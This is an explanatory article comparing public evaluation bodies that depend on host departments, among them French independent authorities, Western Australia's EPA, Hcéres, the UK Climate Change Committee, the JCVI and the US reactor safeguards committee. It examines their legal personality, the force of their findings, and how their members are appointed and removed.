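# Governing bodies that have authority to evaluate but no assets or infrastructure of their own

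## What does it mean to have authority to evaluate but own nothing?

Governments often ask a body separate from the responsible ministry to evaluate something, such as a mining proposal, a university laboratory or the treatment of prisoners. Some of these bodies are large organisations with their own buildings, staff and bank accounts. Others have only their members and a legal mandate, and a ministry provides their office and staff and pays their bills. The members still reach their own conclusions, and in principle nobody in the ministry may tell them what to conclude.

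Bodies of this kind assess development projects, propose electoral boundaries and monitor prisons. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is similar. It checks the government's fiscal plans using forecasts that officials elsewhere in government help to prepare. The same arrangement now matters for public institutes that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because most of those models belong to the companies that build them.

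Evaluation authority is a recognised right to judge whether someone else's work, plan or product meets a standard, even if the judgement is not binding. Infrastructure is the staff, premises, computers, data and tools an evaluation needs, along with access to the thing being evaluated. Legal personality, which a company has but a committee ordinarily lacks, is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue or be sued in one's own name. A host department is the ministry or agency that supplies a body's money, staff or offices. Formal independence is the protection from interference that a body's founding rules provide. Actual independence is the degree to which the body decides and publishes without interference in practice, and it can be high when formal independence is low, or the reverse.

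### Five things that come apart

"Owning nothing" is imprecise. A body may have or lack legal personality, money, staff, equipment (including premises) and a right of access to what it evaluates, and having one of these is a poor guide to whether it has the others.

The Independent Monitoring Boards that watch over British prisons have almost no resources of their own. The Cabinet Office guide *Classification Of Public Bodies* describes them as boards of unpaid volunteers without legal personality or their own accounts. The Secretary of State appoints the members, and the department's budget covers their small costs. Yet under section 6 of the Prison Act 1952, a member may enter the prison at any time and has free access to every part of it and to every prisoner. That access is most of what the boards need to do their job.

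Arts Council England is close to the reverse case. It has legal personality, its own employees and its own accounts, but it depends on a grant from a government department. A single official whose office is a legal person may be able to own a building but have only the staff a department lends. An agency with its own recruits and its own appropriation may have no right to see a document that the people it evaluates want to withhold. Access is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it does not appear in anyone's accounts.

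### Who owns, employs, signs and goes to court

For much of the twentieth century, the accepted way to make a public institution autonomous in France was to make it a separate legal person. Gentot (1994) recalls in *Les autorités administratives indépendantes* that until fairly recently, independence for an institution inside the State's own administration seemed indefensible in logic and in law. France nevertheless created such institutions, called independent administrative authorities (*autorités administratives indépendantes*). According to the standard account, which the Association Henri Capitant (2022) reproduced in its law review, these authorities lack legal personality, sit within the State and act in its name. The administrative courts review what they do, but guarantees of organic and functional independence set them apart from the rest of the administration.

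An independent administrative authority cannot own property. The State owns the authority's desks, employs its staff, is the party to its lease, and pays the damages if the authority makes an unlawful decision that injures someone.

The independent public authority (*autorité publique indépendante*) differs on this point. Parliament gave both forms a common statute on 20 January 2017, and article 2 of the text that the Sénat adopted grants legal personality to independent public authorities. Such an authority can therefore hold assets, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Under the companion *Loi organique no 2017-54 du 20 janvier 2017* (2017), only a statute can create an authority of either form, and a statute must fix its composition, its powers and the basic principles of its organisation. A minister therefore cannot create or abolish one by decree.

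A body with legal personality separate from the State's may also fall outside the State's employment rules, and somebody then has to write new ones. The sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, pointed out that the civil service statute, as Parliament had revised it in April 2016, covered the staff of independent administrative authorities but not those of independent public authorities, whose rights and obligations were uncertain.

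American states mostly approach the matter through administrative arrangements. An "administratively attached agency" relies on a department for administrative support but is otherwise independent of it. New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court, defined the form in *Administratively Attached Agency* (1983), a three-paragraph section of the Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA 21-G:10).

Under paragraph I(a), the agency exercises its powers "independently of the department and without approval or control of the department" unless a statute specifically provides otherwise, so exceptions must come from the legislature rather than the head of the department. The agency submits its budget requests through the department under clause (b), and any reports required by law or the governor under clause (c).

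Under clause (a) of paragraph II, the department must help the agency with budgeting, record-keeping and clerical work only if both sides agree in writing. The agency pays its share of the cost, so an agency without money cannot buy this help. Under clause (b), the department must include the agency's budget requests in its own budget "as submitted and without changes". Paragraph III leaves the agency to hire its own personnel under the state's personnel laws, unless another law provides otherwise.

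Clause II(b) is well drafted. It closes the most obvious way for a department to punish an agency attached to it, though the governor and the legislature can still cut the agency's budget request later. Oddly, the clause on reports has no equivalent protection. A department that rewrote a report would presumably violate the general ban on control in clause I(a), but RSA 21-G:10 sets no deadline for forwarding reports and does not prohibit delay. It also does not cover property, lawsuits or access to information. For those, one has to look to each agency's own statute and the general law on claims against the state.

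New Jersey has a similar arrangement because its 1947 constitution requires the legislature to allocate all executive offices among no more than twenty principal departments, with an exception only for temporary commissions created for special purposes. A legislature that wants a permanent independent agency therefore places it "in but not of" a department. This placement is a legal fiction, since the head of the department has no authority over the agency, which in effect reports to the governor. The fiction had real consequences in 2013, when the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the governor could not use his general power of reorganisation to abolish the Council on Affordable Housing, a body of this type. As in New Hampshire, the agency's own statute, rather than the label, determines who owns the assets it uses.

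The UK Cabinet Office distinguishes its main categories of public body by how much freedom from ministerial control each needs. An advisory non-departmental public body, such as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, consists of outside experts who are appointed by the minister and serve in a personal capacity. The sponsoring department funds the body and usually provides a small secretariat of civil servants. The body has no separate legal personality, and it publishes no accounts because its spending counts as the department's. An expert committee sits inside the department and usually has no statutory basis, but the two types are similar enough that the Cabinet Office needs six indicators, including size, duration and frequency of advice, to tell them apart.

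A claimant can ask a court to review the decisions of an unincorporated public body, even though the body has no legal personality. In 1983 the Court of Appeal heard a challenge by Michael Foot, then leader of the Labour Party, to the recommendations of the Boundary Commission for England, which the Cabinet Office also lists as an advisory body without legal personality. The court rejected his challenge on the merits. However, such a body has no money for a claimant to recover.

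A statutory office-holder is one person in a post created by legislation, such as the Commissioner for Public Appointments. Sometimes the post is a "corporation sole", a legal person made up of a single office, so that property and contracts pass from each holder to the next. The holder may have power to employ staff or may rely on civil servants on loan. All of these differ from the ordinary non-departmental public body funded by grant in aid, a general subsidy from its sponsoring department's budget. That body is a legal person outside the Crown, employs its own staff and produces its own accounts, though ministers still normally appoint its chair and non-executive members.

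| Form | Owns property and signs contracts | Employs the staff | Defendant in a claim for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| French independent administrative authority | The State | The State | The State |
| French independent public authority | The authority | The authority | The authority |
| New Hampshire attached agency | Depends on the agency's own statute | The agency, under state personnel laws | Depends on the agency's own statute |
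| New Jersey "in but not of" agency | Depends on the agency's own statute | Depends on the agency's own statute | Depends on the agency's own statute |
| British advisory body | The department | The department employs the secretariat | The department |
| British statutory office-holder | The office, if it is a corporation sole | The department, or the holder where the law allows | The holder or the office |
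| British grant-funded body | The body | The body | The body |

### Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority

Western Australia established its Environmental Protection Authority (EPA) in 1971 to advise on, among other things, whether projects such as mines and ports are environmentally acceptable. According to the EPA's *About the Environmental Protection Authority*, it has nine members, meets monthly, and advises the government publicly. None of the members is a public servant, and under the *Environmental Protection Act 1986* a member who takes a public service job loses the seat.

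Section 8 of the Act is the core of the Authority's independence. It provides that, "subject to this Act", the Minister cannot direct the Authority or its chair. Section 17A requires the Minister to ensure that the Authority has the services and facilities "reasonably necessary" for its functions. The Minister may do this by letting the Authority use the department's officers and facilities, full-time or part-time, on terms that both sides agree to.

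The people who do the daily work of Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority belong to the Department of Water and Environmental Regulation. EPA Western Australia's *Code of conduct* (2025) lists the street address, telephone number and e-mail of EPA Services, a unit inside that department, as the Authority's own. The State owns the copyright in EPA Western Australia's *Environmental Protection Authority Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), although anyone who wants to reproduce the report needs written permission from the Authority's chair.

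The words "subject to this Act" in section 8 matter because the Act gives the Minister and the department several roles in the Authority's work. The department's chief executive may attend any meeting of the Authority and join the discussion, but may not vote. The Minister may convene a meeting to discuss a matter on which he or she has asked for advice. If the Authority wants information on environmental management from another minister, it can ask its own Minister to seek it. It needs the Minister's approval to delegate its powers, and each year it must report on how it has had regard to the Minister's statement of expectations. None of these provisions lets the Minister or the department dictate a finding. The Authority runs its own procedure, must publish its minutes, and may specify the standards and the methods of sampling and testing. It therefore has design authority, which is control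 over what it tests and how, but much of the infrastructure authority, which is control over the resources and data that a test needs, lies with the Minister and the department.

Successive governments have reorganised the Authority's support staff. For a time one person both chaired the Authority and ran the department that served it. EPA Western Australia's *Environmental Protection Authority's 50th Anniversary* dates the separation of the two jobs to 1992 and that of the Authority from the department to the start of 1994. Parliament had added section 17A, the duty to supply, in 1993, evidently because an Authority without its own department needed someone to be obliged to lend it one. In 2009 the government gave the Authority more support by creating a dedicated Office of the Environmental Protection Authority, which had its own staff, budget and management, according to Energy News Bulletin's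 *EPA gets greater independence*. In 2017 another government merged that office into the present department.

Throughout these moves the Authority remained a statutory body with the same basic task, but the management of the people drafting its assessments changed. This was a large change, and it didn't require abolishing the Authority. A similar change happened recently in Canberra, where the territory's independent environment authority relies on an office of officials. A government reorganisation in 2025–26 moved that office into a new City and Environment Directorate. In its *Report on the 2025 26 Statement of Expectations*, the ACT Environment Protection Authority welcomes the move as a chance to "strengthen alignment between regulatory, policy and delivery functions" while keeping its operational independence. The move may do both, but one would ordinarily expect an independent authority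 to be wary of closer alignment with policy.

### Hcéres, and what legal personality bought it

France's Haut Conseil de l'évaluation de la recherche et de l'enseignement supérieur (Hcéres) evaluates universities, degree programmes and research units. It replaced an earlier agency, Aeres, in 2014 and began as an independent administrative authority, without legal personality. The research programming law of December 2020 made it an independent public authority.

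Under the general rule of 2017, the conversion gave Hcéres the capacity to own assets, sign contracts and litigate in its own name, which the State had previously done for it, but it gave Hcéres no independent wealth. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale put its budget at €24 million in 2024 and wanted to return the money to the research budget, where they thought it belonged. Nor did the conversion make its findings binding. SNESUP, the university teachers' union, pointed out in *Sauver le HCERES pour sauver la démocratie* (2025) that Hcéres writes opinions and the ministry makes the accreditation decisions.

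In *Mon projet est celui d'une réforme en profondeur* (Larousserie and Le Nevé, 2025), Hcéres president Coralie Chevallier defended the body's status by saying that the State does not choose the evaluation criteria. Hcéres sets them in consultation, with the support of a governing college that represents the different parties in the sector, and she said this structure would let it refuse any biased criteria that politicians tried to insert. She described the independence written into the law as a protection and a counterweight. She may well be right, but this protection comes from the guarantee of independence and the composition of the college, and an independent administrative authority can have both. Legal personality gives a body control over its administration, but does not obviously make it freer to reject a bad criterion.

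It also did not keep the top post filled. Hcéres had been under interim leadership for 18 months when Chevallier took over, as she noted in News Tank's *Hcéres simplification massive des évaluations réduire de moitié leur durée* (2025).

Deputies on the finance committee voted to abolish Hcéres during the first examination of the 2025 budget, but the government set that vote aside by using article 49.3 of the Constitution, which lets it pass a bill without a vote on the text. On 24 March 2025, a special committee of the Assemblée nationale added the abolition to a bill on simplifying economic life. The government proposed to remove it in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 1965* (2025), but deputies rejected the amendment in April. The minister for higher education called the abolition an "act of war" against academic freedoms. France Universités, which represents university heads, warned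 in News Tank's *Suppression du Hcéres à l'AN* (2025) that universities might have a form of evaluation imposed on them, against the principle of their autonomy.

Supporters of abolishing Hcéres argued mainly that it was expensive and burdensome. They cited a 2021 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which put the average cost of an evaluation at €11,000 for a laboratory and between €33,000 and €50,000 for an institution. The auditors also found that Hcéres could not track the cost of each evaluation precisely and had made no real effort to restrain its rising spending. The sponsors of another abolition amendment, in the Assemblée nationale, wanted to return evaluation to universities and other institutions.

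Houlié (2025) gives what seems the best reply in *Amendement no 691*, although he did not in the end move the amendment. He argues that abolishing Hcéres would leave the legal obligation to evaluate in force, so the State would have to build new structures to meet it. The duty to evaluate is legally separate from the organisation that carries it out, so a legislature that removes the organisation alone only reopens the question of who evaluates, with the ministry as an obvious candidate.

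A joint committee of deputies and senators dropped the abolition of Hcéres on 20 January 2026, and both chambers confirmed this in votes on 14 and 15 April, according to Minovez (2026), in *Évaluation des unités de recherche et Hcéres*. The same law abolished several advisory bodies. When the Constitutional Council reviewed it in May 2026, it struck out many other provisions but let those abolitions stand, as Boursorama's *Loi simplification* reported. Hcéres has since created a department for private higher education.

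Minovez, who writes for the same union, is not reassured. He argues that Hcéres still serves the ministry, with appointed department heads and experts it co-opts, and he would prefer peers elected by academics. His view is partisan and he offers little evidence of ministerial instructions, but his complaint does not depend on them. If Hcéres chooses the evaluators and the ministry's policy shapes what it looks for, separate legal personality is irrelevant. Legal personality is also no defence against a parliamentary majority. Members of parliament tried to close Hcéres while the executive fought to keep it, although the usual fear is that the executive will cripple an evaluator that displeases it.

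### Why governments build them this way

One reason for a body to own nothing is that it can be set up faster. The Cabinet Office notes that an office inside a department usually needs no legislation and no separate vote of money, so a minister can have one quickly. But it adds that such an office faces "far more direct ministerial control and accountability" than an arm's-length body would. Owning nothing also saves money, since a body that borrows accountants and meeting rooms need not pay for its own, and British guidance treats any new public body as a last resort. The reason can also be purely legal, as in the case of New Jersey's constitution.

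One argument for such bodies is that they have no assets to defend. Without a payroll to protect, a body has less reason to invent work for itself or soften a finding before the next budget round, and a government can wind it up once the question is settled. The audit court's criticism of Hcéres's spending gives this argument some support. But the argument is weaker than it seems, because the people involved still have interests of their own. Members may want reappointment, and borrowed officials may want promotion in the department that lent them. The same ease of closure also lets a government shut down a body before its question is settled.

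A persistent worry about all such bodies is therefore that whoever supplies them can steer them. Official statisticians treat supply as a form of control. When they decide whether a body belongs to the British public sector, they consider whether government can appoint or veto the people in charge, whether it provides funding with rights over how the body spends it, and whether it can control the day-to-day running. Even if a minister gave up every power to direct the body, several of these indicators would remain.

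How serious this worry is depends on which of the five things the supplier holds and whether it has a stake in the evaluation's outcome. A department that provides meeting rooms to a boundary commission has little leverage and little reason to use it. The position in Western Australia is more delicate because the department that lends the EPA its staff also monitors whether developers comply with the Minister's conditions for their projects, so it has a stake in how strict and workable those conditions are. The Minister, who receives the EPA's advice, must also provide it with services under section 17A, which refers to what is "reasonably necessary" without specifying a sum.

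## What obliges others to act on its findings?

Western Australia's Minister must lend staff and offices to the Environmental Protection Authority, but a minister can ignore an evaluator's findings however well supplied it is. A body without assets has no money to withhold from people who disregard it. Its findings carry force only if the law places duties on both the body and those who receive them. The table lists the usual duties from weakest to strongest.

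| Duty | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate | The body must examine every case of a certain kind | The US reactor safeguards committee must review applications to build power reactors |
| To publish | The finding must be public | The UK Climate Change Committee must publish its advice on carbon budgets |
| To respond | The recipient must answer the finding but may reject it | UK ministers must answer the committee's progress reports |
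| To comply or explain | The recipient must follow the finding or publish reasons for departing from it | UK ministers must give reasons for a carbon budget that differs from the advice |
| To obtain the finding first | The recipient cannot lawfully decide without it | UK ministers must have advice before they change the 2050 emissions target |
| To give effect to the finding | The finding settles what others must do | The health secretary must implement certain vaccine recommendations in England |

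The US Preventive Services Task Force also belongs in the bottom row, because most private health insurers must cover the services it rates highly.

This ranking is rough. A duty to obtain a finding before acting gives the body some control over timing, since the recipient has to wait, but the recipient may then do the opposite of what the finding recommends. A comply-or-explain duty makes disagreement itself harder, because the recipient has to give reasons for it. How much of a hurry a minister is in probably determines which duty bothers them more. A court can quash a decision if the minister never obtained the legally required advice, but judges are reluctant to say that a minister's reasons for rejecting advice were bad.

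### The UK Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee to advise the UK government and the devolved administrations on cutting emissions. The committee is better equipped than most of the bodies in this comparison, with legal personality and its own staff. But it cannot set a carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's net emissions over five years, or compel any department to act. The Act gives it influence by placing duties on ministers, and these are stronger for some of its work than for the rest.

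The strongest obligations concern targets and budgets. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) requires ministers to "obtain, and take into account" the Climate Change Committee's advice before they ask Parliament to change the 2050 target. The committee must also publish advice on the level of each carbon budget. The Secretary of State must take that advice into account and publish the reasons if the proposed budget differs from the recommended level.

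Progress reports have a weaker effect. Every year the Committee on Climate Change tells Parliament and the devolved legislatures how much progress the country has made. Section 37 of the Act obliges the Secretary of State to answer each report's points in a document presented to Parliament, but not to accept any recommendation. The minister must first consult the devolved authorities on a draft. The response is due by 15 October of the same year, though the minister may extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down.

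The Act fixes the timetable for the committee's progress reports, so a minister who dreads the next one cannot prevent it by failing to commission it. Ministers can delay only their own reply. They can also add to the committee's work, since it must advise on other climate matters at their request, according to a memorandum by the UK Government.

In 2019 the government published its responses to two of the committee's reports on the 15 October deadline, telling Parliament, according to Hansard (2019), that it did so to meet the Act's requirements. Later responses have come after that date. UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) is dated 30 March 2023, and UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) 2023 Annual Progress Report* (2023) came out on 26 October. The response to the 2025 report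 joined the official collection, UK Government's *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), on 29 October 2025. Ministers can extend the period, so these dates do not prove a breach, but they do suggest that the deadline is flexible. In Northern Ireland's climate law, *Section 47* instead gives the responsible department six months from the day it receives a report.

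The budget duties faced a harder test over the fourth carbon budget, which covered 2023 to 2027. Ministers set it in 2011 at the level the committee had recommended, but they promised to review it in 2014, and parts of the government wanted it loosened. The Act allows ministers to alter a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since they set it, and only after getting the committee's advice. The committee advised that circumstances had not changed enough, and in July 2014 the government left the budget unchanged. Ministers might have done so anyway, but to loosen it they would have had to publish reasons that contradicted the committee's published analysis, and then perhaps defend them in court.

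### The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises UK health ministers on vaccines. Some of its recommendations bind the health secretary, whereas none of the Climate Change Committee's advice is binding. The JCVI has this power even though its formal status is among the lowest of any kind of body in British government. It was a statutory advisory committee until 2013, when the government reconstituted it as a departmental expert committee, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

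The binding force comes from regulations that took effect in England on 1 April 2009. Regulation 2, headed *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*, applies only if a recommendation meets five conditions:

- It concerns a new vaccination, or a change to an existing one, under a national programme.
- The full committee made it, rather than a sub-committee.
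- It answers a question that the Secretary of State referred to the committee.
- It rests on an assessment showing that the vaccination is cost-effective.
- It does not concern vaccination for travel or for people's jobs.

If a recommendation meets all five conditions, the Secretary of State must make arrangements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the health service implements it. The government intended this duty to give individuals a right they could enforce in court. The duty lapses if the committee withdraws the recommendation. Everything else the committee decides is "merely advisory", according to *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination*, an account of the committee's role and procedures.

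The condition about referral matters most because it lets the health secretary decide whether the committee's advice can be binding on them. The committee may advise on whatever it considers appropriate, but its unprompted advice is not binding. Under older terms of reference reproduced by the NITAG Resource Center, it must make a recommendation when the health secretary asks for one under the regulations. A minister who suspects that a recommendation would be expensive can choose not to ask for it, although in practice that would be awkward to explain.

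Cost-effectiveness gives the government a second way to delay. In March 2014 the JCVI recommended vaccinating infants against meningitis B, provided the government could buy the vaccine at a cost-effective price. The government and the manufacturer took about a year to agree on one, and vaccination began in September 2015. The condition protects taxpayers by stopping a manufacturer from charging whatever it likes after the committee recommends its vaccine. But it also means a recommendation can be held up by a commercial negotiation that the committee does not conduct.

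Regulation 2 compels the Secretary of State to provide what the JCVI recommends, but it does not forbid providing what the committee declines to recommend. In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccination for all healthy 12 to 15-year-olds. It thought the benefit to their own health was slightly greater than the known harms, but too small to justify a universal offer, and it suggested that ministers consult the UK's chief medical officers about wider effects such as lost schooling. The chief medical officers favoured an offer, and ministers went ahead.

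### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has statutory duties because the government once ignored it. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that it did not have enough evidence that a proposed fast reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and did not release the committee's letter. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act and required its reports on licence applications to be public.

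Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to fifteen members. The Commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civil nuclear power, appoints them. The committee reviews the safety studies and licence applications that the NRC refers to it, and advises on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors and on proposed safety standards. Section 182b requires it to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The NRC's own rules, published by FindLaw, require that the agency refer these applications to the committee and that the committee's report go on the public record unless it contains classified material.

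A company triggers the committee's review by applying for a permit, and the NRC cannot lawfully waive it. Once the NRC has the committee's report, it may license the reactor over the committee's objections, but everyone can see that it did. The committee can slow an application down because the NRC must have the report before it issues a license. The NRC can also affect the pace. Its staff coordinate the committee's technical and administrative support, prepare its budget and schedule its subcommittee topics, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

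On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which reorganised the NRC. Section 4(b) (Federal Register, 2025) directs the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" for its statutory obligations, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that this was counterintuitive because the committee had recently expanded its membership and expertise to handle new reactor designs.

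An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the reviews required by statute survived. The committee scheduled its review of the Kemmerer plant's construction permit for 20 November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025). A good deal of other work rested only on the NRC's own regulations and had no such protection. One regulation, in eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, sent the committee every application to renew a reactor's licence. Another, in FindLaw's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, allowed it to review certain safety matters on its own initiative.

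On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule that would remove much of this layer. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule ends the compulsory referral of renewals and the committee's reviews of safety research every three years. It also withdraws the committee's power to recommend a new regulation and receive a response within 90 days, a duty similar to the one British ministers owe the Climate Change Committee. The rule excludes from the committee's reviews subjects that the NRC considers tangential to a plant's safety, such as physical security and emergency response beyond the site. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

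The NRC estimates savings of only about $390,000 a year at a 7% discount rate. Speed is the more serious motive, because the executive order also set tight deadlines for licensing. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the reform directs the committee's expertise to where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also endorsed it. Halnon owes his seat to the NRC, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his endorsement.

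The statutory duty thus protected the committee, but the protection has two limits. First, the Act caps membership at fifteen but sets no minimum, so it put no numerical limit on the order to cut personnel. The NRC has now set a minimum of seven, compared with nine members in the past year, and a later rule could lower it. Second, the work the duty protects depends on who interprets the law, and here the interpreter was the NRC, the agency the committee advises. Section 29 covers advice on the hazards of existing reactors, but the NRC's summary of the statutory minimum mentions only new reactors and proposed safety standards.

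Congress can also reduce the reviews that the law requires. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would have the committee review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". The committee could propose a review but could not begin one without a request. The bill would also let the NRC designate the committee's chair, whom the members now choose. In the section on temporary operating licences, present law treats the committee's report as required, and the bill would insert the words "if applicable". The House passed the bill in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and it then awaited action in the Senate.

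Few people in this dispute object to a narrower focus. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) proposed that the NRC direct the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues two years before the executive order. At a congressional hearing on the proposed legislation, former commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield said that the committee had given the NRC valuable second opinions, and that the legislation would make it more efficient without eroding independence (EIN Presswire, *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*). The sponsor argues that giving every application the same review could create a bottleneck as more advanced reactors arrive (Office of Rep. Harshbarger, *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*).

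The disagreement is about who chooses what the committee examines. Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that considered the bill, supported the narrower focus but opposed letting the NRC decide whether a review happens, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Her colleague Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited two problems that the committee had identified independently, a cooling vulnerability in NuScale's small reactor and a corrosion issue in Kairos Power's Hermes 2. The committee found the NuScale problem while reviewing a design already before it, so that example supports routine review more directly than it supports letting the committee choose its subjects. It still weighs against the bill, because a second opinion is useful mainly for finding unexpected problems, and an agency that requests reviews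 only where it expects problems will miss those.

### Does stronger legal effect protect a body?

A strong duty to act on a body's findings may protect the body from being deprived of resources, but it also gives others more reason to seek control of it. If the government cannot license a reactor without a committee's report, withholding resources from the committee delays the government's own work. But a minister who has to act on an evaluator's findings also has more reason to appoint allies to it than one who can ignore them.

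Compulsory review has both protected the reactor committee and exposed it to criticism. It preserved the committee's central task when a president wanted its work cut to the minimum, but it also allowed the bill's sponsor to call the committee a potential bottleneck. The bill, which would have been unnecessary if the committee's reports had always been optional, would let the NRC decide when the committee conducts a review and who chairs it.

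The JCVI has kept its binding power since 2009, even through its own reconstitution, but this is limited evidence that strong duties last. Ministers choose the questions and its recommendations must be cost-effective, so ministers have had less need to control the answers. The Climate Change Committee cannot bind anyone, yet the government's duty to explain itself every year seems to have been enough to provoke hostility. In October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, under which the committee exists.

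The protective argument seems right about neglect, since a government finds it harder to forget a body when the law makes it wait for that body's report. The reply is more convincing about capture. A government that dislikes a binding finding can ask the legislature to repeal the duty, avoid triggering it, or change the people who make the finding. If the law prevents avoidance and the legislature will not repeal the duty, changing the members is the obvious option left. A drafter who strengthens a body's legal effect therefore needs to strengthen its members' protection at the same time. In the reactor committee's case, the agency that receives the reports already appoints every member.

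## Who appoints its members, and who can dismiss them?

In 2010 the US Congress let the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of unpaid doctors and researchers, decide which preventive treatments most health insurers must cover free of charge. The law called the panel independent but did not say who could dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the health secretary could dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. He has since removed the panel's two leaders and appointed eight new members.

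An evaluator that borrows its staff and offices consists of little more than its members. A large inspectorate can survive a bad chair because its professional staff carry on working, but replacing the members of a committee of sixteen volunteers replaces nearly the whole organization.

### The terms of appointment

In the simplest arrangement, the minister who receives the findings chooses the members alone. This makes the minister clearly responsible for a poor choice, but it also lets the minister pick people who are likely to agree with government policy. Requiring someone else's consent makes that harder. In Britain, the Chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility without the agreement of a House of Commons committee, and the UK and devolved governments choose the Climate Change Committee's members jointly. However, anyone whose consent is required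 can keep a seat empty by withholding it.

Qualifications restrict an appointer's choice only if they are specific. The Task Force's members must by statute have "appropriate expertise", a standard many doctors meet. In Western Australia, a member of the Environmental Protection Authority who takes a public service job loses the seat. That rule covers much less, but its meaning is clear. Some laws regulate the panel as a whole. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most US advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", so an appointer can break the law even if each member is qualified.

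The Task Force's members serve four-year terms that end in different years. A secretary who filled seats only as they came free would need about two years to choose half the panel, so its outlook would change gradually. If the secretary can dismiss members early, staggered terms don't prevent a sudden change. If terms are renewable, a member who wants a second one has a reason to please the appointer towards the end of the first. A single longer term avoids this, but members then leave just as they have become good at the work.

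At-will removal means the appointer can dismiss a member without showing misconduct, incapacity or any other cause. American courts presume this power when a department head appoints an officer and the statute does not mention removal. Congress usually overrides the presumption with a set phrase that allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A weaker safeguard lets the appointer dismiss for any reason but requires notice and a written explanation. This makes a dismissal embarrassing, but ministers sometimes go ahead anyway, as the British home secretary did when he dismissed the borders inspector in 2024.

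An appointer can also weaken a body by leaving seats vacant. A quorum rule, which sets how many members must take part in a valid decision, prevents two or three remaining members from acting for the whole body, but it also means that enough vacancies will stop the body from making decisions at all. Drafters often keep the body working by letting members stay until their successors arrive, although a member whose term has expired is easy to replace and is presumably aware of that.

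### Kennedy v. Braidwood

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the Task Force in 1984 to grade preventive services such as cancer screening. An A or B means the evidence shows a worthwhile net benefit, a C or D means little or none, and an I means the evidence is insufficient. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, provides the Task Force with administrative, research and technical support. The grades were purely advisory until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most private health plans to cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services now have an A or B.

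Braidwood Management, a business that insures about 70 employees, did not want to pay for some of these services. It sued, along with another business and several individuals, over how the members were appointed. The Constitution requires the President to nominate "principal officers" and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let a department head alone appoint "inferior officers". No president had ever asked the Senate to confirm a Task Force member, so if the members were principal officers, their appointments were invalid. A federal court in Texas agreed that they were principal officers and barred the government from enforcing against Braidwood any coverage requirement based on ratings since 2010. The appeals court largely upheld that decision.

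Both sides in the Supreme Court case *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) accepted that the members had become officers of some kind in 2010, when their ratings began to bind insurers. They disagreed about whether the members were inferior officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises at some level. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, found that the health secretary was that official because he had two kinds of control.

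One was the secretary's power to dismiss Task Force members at will. The power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss, and no statute limited that power here. Kavanaugh quoted earlier decisions in which the Court had called removal at will a "powerful tool for control" and said that an officer's wish to keep the job creates "here-and-now subservience".

The other was the secretary's power to review ratings before they bind insurers. A new A or B rating cannot bind insurers for at least a year, and only ratings "in effect" bind them. The majority read several statutes on the secretary's supervision of the Public Health Service as letting him declare during that year that a rating is not in effect. He could also issue a regulation under which no rating takes effect until he approves it.

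If the Task Force gives an A to a screening test that the secretary thinks is worthless, he can block the rating himself. He can also ask the panel to reconsider, dismiss the members who refuse, and ask their replacements to withdraw the rating before the year is up. Braidwood objected that the secretary could not order the panel to award an A or B. Kavanaugh answered that a superior officer does not need that power, and that the secretary could sometimes get the same result by replacing members who would not give the grade.

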